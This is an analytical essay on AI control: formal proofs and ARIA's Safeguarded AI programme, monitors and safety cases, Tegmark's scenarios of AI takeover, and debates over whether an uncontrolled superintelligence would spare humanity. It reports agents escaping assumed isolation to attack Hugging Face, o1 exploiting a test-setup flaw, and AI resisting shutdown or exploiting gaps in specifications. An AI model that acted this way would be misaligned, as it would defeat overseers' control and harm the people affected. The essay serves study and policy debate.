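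Nobody has turned a large language model into an equivalent readable program. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge as a program, which might be too late. They hope a second AI could write such a program by studying the first one's parameters. Some knowledge may have no short description. A program that recognises faces or idioms might consist of millions of special cases, which would be no easier to verify than the network.

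They also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that theirs is the only path to guaranteed control. Under this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They infer that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be a way to make the system unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it.

But the situation in which safety fails need not be the real one. Suppose the axioms specify that a laboratory's door is locked but not whether it has windows. We can't prove from these axioms that burglars will stay out, because the axioms also fit a laboratory with an open window. The real laboratory may still have no windows. For a computer with finite memory and a precise requirement on its outputs, the argument is sound, because checking every case would be a proof. That proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known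 proof doesn't show a flaw.

### Guaranteed safe AI, and a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a specification, a world model and a verifier, but the AI itself may be a neural network that nobody understands. The result could be a proof that the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit, rather than zero.

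They rank the ways of providing each ingredient. The scale for world models runs from having none, through simulators that nobody can inspect and models that human experts have checked, to models derived from the laws of physics. The top level is a proof that needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the possible behaviour it hasn't covered.

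A simplified power grid shows how the ingredients fit together. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and equipment may disconnect or be damaged if the frequency strays too far. In this example, a neural network reads x, the frequency's difference from 50 hertz, every second and adjusts the power supply.

- **Specification:** x must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
- **World model:** a second later, the difference is x + u + w, where u is the effect of the network's adjustment and w is the effect of unexpected changes in supply and demand. The engineers assume that w is between −0.1 and 0.1.
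- **Question for the verifier:** is x + u between −0.4 and 0.4 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5?

This question is about a network with one input, so a tool like those in the competition could easily answer it. If the answer is yes, the difference is still between −0.5 and 0.5 after adding w. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so checking one step guarantees that the specification holds forever, provided x starts within the limits.

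A real grid has many variables, and it isn't obvious which combinations are safe to start from. Engineers look for a function that gives each state of the grid a number, with low numbers for safe states, and try to prove that the controller never lets the number rise above a set limit. A related kind, the Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles down, as a ball in a bowl loses height until it comes to rest. These functions serve as certificates because anyone can check that they meet the required conditions without knowing how they were found.

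For a complicated system, the function may be too hard for anyone to write by hand. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training a second neural network to compute the function, and gives a network that controls a power grid as an example. If the training goes badly, the check fails and shows where, and the engineers can use that result to train a better second network. A poor certificate therefore delays the work but doesn't produce a false guarantee.

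Researchers have done this on a small scale. The 2026 competition included a network with 275 parameters that combined a controller for a simulated drone with its Lyapunov function. It also included networks with up to 680,000 parameters that plan how much electricity each power station should supply. For these, the tools had to show that the plans didn't overload lines or break voltage limits by more than a set amount when demand varied. The researchers who proposed the power problems acknowledge that the variations they allow don't exactly match physical laws.

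### What a world model leaves out

The main objection to these proposals is that a proof about a world model doesn't cover what the model omits. Andrew Dickson made this case against Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple's approach in 2024. In the grid example, if a large power station fails and w is −0.3, the frequency could fall 0.7 hertz below its target even though the proof contains no mistake. For the simulated drone, the researchers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so even a perfect proof applies to the network rather than the equations.

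A weaker version of this objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes. He warns that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. A more serious problem, which they also mention, is that no one can work out from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on details of human cells that people have to measure.

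One of their replies is to make the model conservative, so that it allows a set of behaviours rather than predicting exactly what a person will do. The proof must then work for every behaviour in the set. The grid's engineers could likewise allow w to be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, and the verifier would have to show that x + u stays between −0.2 and 0.2. A controller that halves the difference every second meets the original requirement but not this one, since it can leave x + u as high as 0.25.

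If a model allows too many behaviours, no useful system can be proved to meet its specification. For example, if the model allows people to jump in front of a driverless car at any moment, engineers can't guarantee that the car will never hit anyone unless it never moves. They then have to weaken the specification or exclude some behaviour from the model, and people might still behave in the excluded ways.

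Another reply is to put a number on the uncertainty, as in the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each of n steps. Power cuts have decades of records from which to estimate ε, but the effects of a new technology on society have none, so the problem becomes how to choose ε. Allowing for uncertainty about which model is right can help with gradual errors, but a possibility that none of the models includes still has no effect on the result.

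A third protection is to watch for surprises while the system runs. A monitor could compare the frequency with what the model predicts, and switch to a simpler backup controller if w goes outside its range. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single system. The backup works best when trouble develops slowly enough for it to respond. It can still disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid after a power station fails, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that a chatbot has already given someone.

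Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to understand only enough of the world for one plan to succeed and may try several.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If engineers write down that w is at most 0.1, they can argue about that limit and measure w. Making assumptions explicit is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong.

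### ARIA changes course

The largest test of the idea so far is the £59 million ARIA programme, which runs from 2024 until the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. In his plan, a verifier would act as a gatekeeper, letting an AI's proposals take effect only if they came with a proof. He hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

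In November 2025 he cancelled a competition to select a team that would train specialised AI models to write these proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to write them anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the training to the programme's software tools.

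ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says one reason was that developers had openly released powerful and potentially dangerous AI, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can use the same AI without one. Ammann, who took over as programme director, wrote in the new plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She now wants to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with software that attackers can't break into. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control.

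None of this shows that the original approach would have failed technically. ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI. But the programme has moved away from demonstrating that a powerful AI could run an important physical system under a guarantee, and we would have learned most about alignment from that demonstration. Verified firewalls would be valuable and would make it harder for an AI to attack anything, but they wouldn't affect the AI's goals or what it tells people.

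The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing, and one gives an idea of how much work a world model takes. To model the supply of medicines, a team at the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its mathematical models.

### When proofs become cheap

Dalrymple was probably right that AI would soon help a great deal with proofs. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, a tool called Vibecheck, proved 1,947 properties, only 35 fewer than the winner. Two researchers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. seL4 took 25 person-years. These are very different kinds of work, but a reduction in effort on anything like this scale would make proofs practical for many more programs.

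Ammann argues that trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 lines of code and a million lines of proof. People don't have to read either, but they still have to read the specification, because a proof checker can't determine whether the specification describes what they want.

A firewall's specification can easily go wrong. If it says only that no unauthorised message gets through, a firewall that blocks everything meets it. Adding that authorised messages must get through rules this out, but a firewall that delays each of them by a week would still pass. Dalrymple thinks an AI will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of mistakes in the program, but a gap in the specification is just as easy to exploit, and training an AI to produce as many accepted proofs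 as possible can reward it for exploiting such gaps.

ARIA is therefore paying for tools that help people find gaps in specifications, for example by showing them strange behaviour that a draft would allow. It also funds six teams from fields such as law and economics to study how a society could choose its specifications. Experts can probably agree on a specification for a firewall, but for an AI that advises governments they would face the difficulties of defining human values, and making proofs easier to produce wouldn't help with those.

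Even proofs that are easy to produce have to be about the program that people actually run. The Java version of TimSort showed that people can prove one version of a program correct and run another. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it is about the system the company is using.

### Safety cases, ratings and tests

In 2026, the companies that build the most capable models offer safety cases, risk ratings and test results for them rather than formal guarantees. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, or that safeguards would prevent such harm. OpenAI has applied the idea to the period before release in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Anthropic reports its tests and risk assessment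 in a system card published with each major model, including Claude Opus 5.5.

A risk rating sorts models by how much harm they could do. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary of the levels Anthropic introduced in 2023, a model at level 2 shows early signs of dangerous abilities, and one at level 3 substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. Such a rating helps a company decide how much protection a model needs, but doesn't measure how likely that protection is to fail.

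Tests provide much of the evidence for both. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, a fixed set of tests is at level 2, and automated searches for bad behaviour are at levels 4 and 5, well below the level 8 that they require for a strong guarantee. The evidence still has some value. People fly in aircraft whose safety rests partly on testing, but an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it detects a test.

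A safety case can also use arithmetic. Suppose two monitors watch an AI, and each misses one harmful action in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action only once in 10,000. But if the monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the same actions, in which case the rate is still one in a hundred. So even when the arithmetic is correct, the lower figure holds only if the mistakes really are independent.

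In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been assumed to be isolated, but METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

A formal proof that assumed isolation would have been no more useful here than a safety case that assumed it. Engineers could replace part of this assumption with a proof by running each agent on a verified kernel like seL4. They would then rely on fewer assumptions, including that nobody had given the agents a connection they shouldn't have.

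## The range of outcomes between human control and dependence on AI

Verified software might help people keep a superintelligence confined, but they could also put it in government, give it a single narrow job, bargain with it or never build it. Four questions help to compare these arrangements:

- Who sets the goals?
- Who can reverse a decision?
- Who provides the means of life, such as food, power and medicine?
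- Does people's welfare rest on the AI's goodwill, so that they do well only as long as it chooses to treat them well?

Dependence and loss of control don't always occur together. People in a city rely on a company for their water, but they can elect a council that replaces the company. People could also grow all their own food and still live under a machine that overrules them on one subject.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

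*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve ways the race to build advanced AI could turn out, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. The scenarios are stories without probabilities, and Tegmark wants readers to work out which future they would prefer. He doesn't sort them by these four questions, so some answers in the table are debatable.

| Scenario | Who sets the goals? | Who can reverse a decision? | Who provides the means of life? | Does welfare rest on the AI's goodwill? |
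|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People | People | Robots that people direct | No |
| 1984 | A human bureaucracy | Nobody | People | No |
| Reversion | A small team, once | Distant descendants, perhaps | People, by farming | No, once the AI is gone |
| Self-destruction | People | Nobody | Nobody, in the end | No |
| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | The same people | The AI | No, while it stays confined |
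| Gatekeeper | People, with one exception | People, with the same exception | People and simpler robots | Partly |
| Libertarian utopia | Each owner of property | Each owner, for their own property | Mostly machines | Yes, since AIs could ignore human property |
| Protector god | People, with secret steering | The AI | People, with secret help | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | The AI | The AI | The AI | Yes |
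| Zookeeper | The AI | The AI | The AI | Yes, and it has little |
| Descendants | The AI | The AI | The AI | Yes, until the last person dies |
| Conquerors | The AI | Nobody | Nobody | It has none |

In "1984", a worldwide surveillance state bans research on superintelligence. In "reversion", a team uses its AI to return everyone to medieval farming and then destroys the AI. AI replaces people gently as births decline in "descendants" and kills them in "conquerors".

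Tegmark's egalitarian utopia, taken from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, has no superintelligence. Robots make whatever people ask for, using free designs and recycled materials, and everyone gets an income that covers any reasonable need. People therefore rely on machines for almost everything without having to obey them. The exception is Vertebrane, a network that many people connect their brains to. Its computers monitor what users see and hear, and can temporarily stop them from moving if they seem about to commit a crime. Tegmark doubts that this society would last, because technology keeps advancing and Vertebrane might become superintelligent.

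Tegmark uses "gatekeeper" to mean a superintelligence that prevents anyone from creating another one and otherwise interferes as little as possible. (Dalrymple's gatekeeper is a different system, which checks an AI's proposals.) It might begin by spreading the idea that people are better off without superintelligence. If researchers carried on regardless, it could sabotage their work or erase their memories of it. People would otherwise govern themselves, and the gatekeeper wouldn't step in even if they were about to wipe themselves out. If people later decided they needed a superintelligence, for example to spread life beyond the Solar System, they couldn't remove the gatekeeper.

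In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use what it invents. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default. To be safe, the controllers can use only inventions that they understand and can build themselves, so they get less than a free superintelligence could provide. If rivals each have a confined AI, whoever seems to be ahead may strike first, and those behind may loosen the confinement to catch up. The controllers also need a form of government that lasts as long as the AI does, but most organisations fall apart within decades. Tegmark's best example of a durable organisation is the Catholic Church, which critics accuse both of changing too little and of changing too much. He also asks whether confinement would be fair to a conscious AI.

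The protector god looks after people in secret. In the 1930s it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke, and it could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck. To avoid suspicion, it lets some preventable suffering happen and may hold back human technology. People in this world would get the four questions wrong because they would think they were in charge. They would unknowingly live under what philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it.

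The benevolent dictator scenario is the most generous version of the pet outcome, and Tegmark calls it "a highly enriched zoo environment". Everybody knows that the AI is in charge. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including ones for learning, parties, wildlife and various religions. Some rules apply everywhere, such as bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent exile from that sector. The AI also limits how many children people have. Most people are happy, though some find life pointless because the AI has already discovered everything, and those who want more say in running society keep quiet because resistance would be suicidal.

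The zookeeper AI gives people much less. It keeps some of them for the same reasons we keep pandas, and provides food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that zoos aim to please their visitors more than their pandas. He also describes how such a zoo could arise by accident, when designers tell a friendly AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. The AI does so by confining them in a vast compound with virtual reality and drugs, then uses the rest of the planet for something else. A proof that the AI met its specification would not have prevented this, because the zoo satisfies the specification.

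### A family that wants to live on a volcano

Suppose a couple with two children wants to farm the slopes of a volcano. The soil is rich and the land is cheap, but the AI estimates a one in ten chance of a deadly eruption within thirty years.

An enslaved god only gives its forecast. Its controllers decide whether to publish it and whether to forbid the farm. The family can appeal if the controllers allow independent courts. If the family insists, the police may remove them, much as they might today. In a worse version of this world, the controllers want the land for themselves, and no court will hear the case.

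Under a gatekeeper AI, human officials would decide whether the family could take the risk of the volcano, and a human court would hear any appeal. They might well allow it. The gatekeeper might not warn anyone, even if it knew the date of the eruption. But if the parents started building a superintelligence to predict eruptions, the gatekeeper might make them forget the idea overnight.

With a protector god, the parents believe the choice is theirs. Then the seller changes his mind, or one parent gets an attractive job offer in another country. They never find out that the AI arranged it, so they can't appeal. If they turn down the job and buy another plot, the AI can try again, or let them settle and send a worrying dream the night before the eruption. It might also let them die if saving them would make its intervention too obvious.

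The benevolent dictator would probably offer a safer hillside that is equally fertile. Tegmark doesn't mention a rule against risking one's own life, so the parents may be free to go, but the AI could decide that taking the children counts as harming them. The family can appeal only to the AI. If they set off anyway, the bracelets that everyone has to wear can sedate them, and they may end up in the prison sector for retraining.

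An AI that keeps humans as a zookeeper keeps animals doesn't ask a family what they want. It might keep them away from a volcano to protect its breeding stock, or put them on one because it enjoys watching people farm there. If they escape, it brings them back.

The family is probably safest under the benevolent dictator and has the most genuine choice under the gatekeeper, so how we rank these outcomes depends on how much we value the freedom to make a fatal mistake.

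### Stopping short of superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre argues that people should not build superintelligence at all. A physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, he wants governments to prevent the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. Companies could still build powerful tools for medicine, research and other work. In a 2025 summary, he proposes hard limits on computing power, stricter liability for developers and comprehensive safety standards. People would still set the goals and could reverse their decisions, and their welfare wouldn't depend on an AI's goodwill.

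Tegmark wrote in 2017 that only a worldwide totalitarian state could make everyone give up technology on a broad scale, because countries that refused would become rich and powerful enough to take over. Aguirre asks people to give up much less. *Keep the Future Human* cites precedents that include limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. The limits on nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent, since nine countries have them. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to check as long as training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but governments would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power.

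### Bargaining with AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as companies can. The plan is meant to keep humans safe, and it doesn't depend on AI being conscious or kind.

They argue that current law pushes people and AI towards conflict. A company owns its AI and will want to shut it down or retrain it if their goals differ. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers here are invented to show how it works, and the human payoff comes first in each pair.

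| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't fix this, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI becomes more capable, and because it helps one side only at the other's expense. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time for a cancer cure, and each deal leaves both sides better off. If years of such trade add 5 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is then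 worth 8 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4.

With these numbers, trade makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack, so a side that expects war may start one. People also need to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. If an AI can either design 100 molecules or paint 10 portraits in an hour, it gives up 10 molecules for each portrait it paints, so it gains by buying portraits from people for less than that. But if a later AI can paint 100,000 portraits in the same hour, it gives up only a thousandth of a molecule for each one and won't pay people more than that, so they could starve even while trading with it.

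Tegmark raises a similar objection to his libertarian utopia, where only property rights protect people. The machines there want nothing from people except land, and he asks why they would keep paying for it. Salib and Goldstein's argument works best while the AI would lose a lot in a war and people still make things it wants. They acknowledge that rights won't prevent every conflict and that AI could use contracts to gain power, but think the benefits outweigh this risk. They also argue that courts could fine an AI that owned property, whereas threats can't deter one that already expects people to shut it down.

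### What developers say about who stays in charge

Leading developers disagree about whether people will remain in control. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft described a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within limits they set. OpenAI wrote the same month that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic expects to give AI more freedom as trust grows, but for now it wants to avoid the much bigger step of giving AI power that people can't take back. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in late 2025 that AI will be in charge in the long run and that people need to make sure it is friendly.

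Musk is making a prediction, while the others are mostly saying what should happen, so they may disagree less than it seems. A company can sincerely want people to stay in charge without knowing how to keep them there. According to Salib and Goldstein, the heads of nearly all the major AI companies accept that an advanced AI will have the wrong goals by default.

### Which outcomes need a proof

The case for demanding a formal guarantee is strongest for the gatekeeper, because people get only one attempt at building it and can't correct it afterward. It has to keep the same goal however much it improves itself, which raises the problem of trusting successors. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Tegmark listed how to teach machines to retain our goals among the questions people still have to answer. The gatekeeper's goal is narrower than human happiness, but it could easily "prevent any other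 superintelligence" by destroying every computer, and nobody has precisely defined "while interfering as little as possible".

The longer people plan to keep an enslaved god, the more they need a proof. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand each year, five years of use carries a risk of about half a per cent, which some people might accept in exchange for cures for most diseases. Over 10,000 years, the risk is 99.995 per cent. Tegmark makes the same calculation for accidental nuclear war. A proof could reduce the risk from faulty software, but it probably wouldn't cover the chance that the AI talks someone into letting it out.

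People can't expect a proof that a protector god or a benevolent dictator will be kind, because nobody can specify kindness precisely enough. People who created one would be relying on a good chance that it cared about them. How good that chance has to be depends on the alternative. Handing power to an AI with a 10 per cent chance of turning out cruel might be reasonable if people otherwise faced a 20 per cent chance of dying in a war between rival AIs, but it would be foolish if they could wait twenty years at little risk and improve the odds.

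Proving something narrower than full alignment would still help. For example, people might prove that an AI dictator will always step down if it loses a referendum. They could then reverse the most important decision, which is to let an AI rule, unless the AI was persuasive enough to win every referendum.

People can abandon the egalitarian utopia if it turns out badly, by changing its laws or redesigning its robots. They can also lift Aguirre's limits, and *Keep the Future Human* ends by leaving open going beyond them, given strong safety guarantees and a global discussion. Governments could repeal AI property rights in the early years, but probably not once AI systems owned most of the economy. If a superintelligence rules, people can change the arrangement only if it agrees. This favours starting with arrangements that people can abandon, even though people will die in the meantime of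 diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

### When a few people keep control

People could also learn to control AI and still lose their freedom to whoever controls it. Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario can lead to a world without poverty or disease, or to one where the controllers live like gods and use everyone else for entertainment. In the second case, the AI works exactly as its owners intend, and a proof that it always obeys them would make their position more secure.

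Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. An obedient AI could replace most of them. Tegmark quotes a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, the East German secret police, who recalled that his department could tap only forty phones at once and had to drop one person to add another, a limit that AI removes. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human bureaucracy stays in power for thousands of years using AI much simpler than a superintelligence. No one in it is especially powerful or able to change the rules.

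In a later essay linked from the *Keep the Future Human* website, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, anyone who tries to rule the world with a superintelligence will soon lose control of it too. But he might be wrong, and a small group that believes it can keep control has a strong incentive to try.

Measures to stop an AI from escaping human control can concentrate power in a few people, and measures to spread that power can make escape more likely. If governments license only two companies to train the most powerful models, there are fewer places where an AI could escape, but the owners of those companies become much more powerful. Letting everyone have such a model prevents a small group from monopolising it, but a single careless user might lose control of one. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of a confined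 AI would help with both problems, although Tegmark warns that such groups can collude and that dividing power too finely leads to paralysis.

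## Arguments over whether an AI beyond human control would look after people

If nobody can overrule a superintelligence, people's lives depend on its goals. In Tegmark's scenarios, those goals range from everyone's happiness to everyone's death. What reasons are there to expect it to keep people alive and well?

Whether an AI beyond human control would look after people depends partly on how they lost control of it. A government might hand power to an AI that had behaved kindly for decades. Or an AI might take power against its developers' wishes, which would suggest that they had failed to give it the goals they intended. Most published arguments concern this second, less hopeful case.

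### Intelligence and goals

Banks' novels assume that very advanced minds are kind. Bostrom argued in 2012 that nobody can take this for granted, because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means roughly skill at working out how to achieve any given goal.

The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves for the ones that lead to the best-scoring positions. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that it fights for every pawn without human-like passion. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would look for ways to lose just as skilfully.

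Some people reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help us. If there are moral facts, it might well discover them, but it would also have to care about them. A con artist can understand exactly how much his victims will suffer and still cheat them. Some philosophers think that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. If this is true of all possible minds, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, needs an exception. But these philosophers haven't persuaded their colleagues.

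The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. It means we can't infer that an AI will be kind because it is intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect indifference either. To expect indifference, we need an argument about how developers make these systems.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to survive as pets

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make such an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its two central points, according to *Resources for Chapter 5* in the book's online supplement, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

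To explain why an AI beyond human control wouldn't care about people, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet people mostly want things that used to go along with doing so, such as sex and sweet food, and they have invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pleasing people may come to want something that merely went along with pleasing them during training. People might not notice while the AI's options were limited. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that once the AI could remake the world, people would flourish only if this were part of the outcome it most preferred.

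Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another. But it is less useful for predicting what AI will want, because developers can look for unwanted desires in a model and retrain it, and evolution had no equivalent process.

An AI might still want something that people could provide, such as company or an interesting mind to study. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could make other minds that suited it better. People bred wolves into dogs, and a superintelligence could redesign people much faster, or start from scratch. If it valued people as part of its own history, it could store a record of their brains without keeping anyone alive.

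In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes the same point using horses. Cars replaced most working horses, but many horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. He accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them, but says it would have to prefer them to the "puppets" it could build from the same atoms.

This argument works against an AI that values a quality, such as being interesting, wherever it finds it, but not against one that is attached to individuals. Someone who loves an old dog won't exchange it for a livelier puppy. Hinton's model for a safe AI is a mother, and she won't exchange her baby for a cleverer one.

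Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to become attached to people as its parents, either. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, they note that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but only a few species care for their parents. Humans are an exception partly because grandparents passed on knowledge and helped to raise children, so families that looked after them did better. An AI has no such history, which is a good reason not to expect the attachment to appear by itself. But this doesn't show that developers couldn't train an AI to have it.

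### The price of sunlight

A common reply is that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun answers this. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures its light, and asks how much energy the AI would lose by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth.

Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius r, about 6,400 kilometres. At Earth's distance d, about 150 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

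πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

The comparison shows that a low price is not a reason to buy something. An AI that doesn't care about people would lose a little by leaving the hole and gain nothing. But the comparison assumes that the AI is indifferent and isn't evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky acknowledges this: Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is.

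If an AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need to leave the hole open for sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing food takes much more energy than eating it provides, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

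The comparison also assumes that the AI would take all the sunlight rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building systems that try harder, because those are more profitable. As an example, he describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. When the program failed to start, the model searched the network, found another mistake in the test setup, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

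This shows persistence at an assigned task, which isn't the same as wanting unlimited resources. A system might search very hard for a cancer drug and stop when it has one. But if there are many superintelligences, a single one that doesn't stop could darken the Earth unless the others prevent it.

### How little concern might be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an entirely indifferent AI would probably kill people, but doubts that AI would be that indifferent. He debated this with Soares in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for it to spare them.

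The main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people is probably delay. Factories that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans, and protecting people would slow that expansion. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month. For an AI that expected to use resources from other stars for ten billion years, a month would be less than one part in 100 billion of that time.

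Christiano argues that people already show the necessary kind of concern. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that to protect wildlife and other creatures that can't repay them. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he thinks it strange to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if many separate causes produced kindness in humans, other causes may well produce it in other minds. That's a fair answer to the claim that kindness must be extremely rare, but we can't tell from humans alone how common it is.

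Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, thinks that after long reflection a mind might stop caring about whichever creatures happen to exist and, as in the substitution argument, prefer to use the same resources for creatures it liked better. Christiano doubts that people would decide this even after thinking for a long time, but neither of them can test his view.

An AI that cares slightly about people may also fail to save them if it would have to give up more to do so. If rival AIs are fighting over the Solar System, one that waits a month to protect people could lose everything. An AI might also kill many people while taking power, when they could still stop it. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, and he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

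Redwood Research breaks down a similar estimate, while warning that these are low-effort notes on a speculative subject. They put the chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough during industrial expansion at 20 per cent. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent, for a motive that exists and suffices. After adjusting for stronger motives and other possibilities, they arrive at these rough chances of extinction:

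| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

The total chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. If people avoid extinction, the notes estimate that about 35 per cent of them would die anyway, which brings the expected death toll to about half of everyone alive.

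The first number matters most. A reader commenting on the notes put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we use 12 per cent and keep the next step the same, the 70 per cent estimate falls to about 10 per cent. The two estimates differ mainly because of judgements about AI psychology that nobody can yet check.

### Usefulness and trade

An AI might also keep people because they are useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock argues that people already work day and night to build machines' chips and power stations. He also argues that machines do best in cold, dry space and needn't compete for the Earth, and he doesn't expect AI to exterminate anyone.

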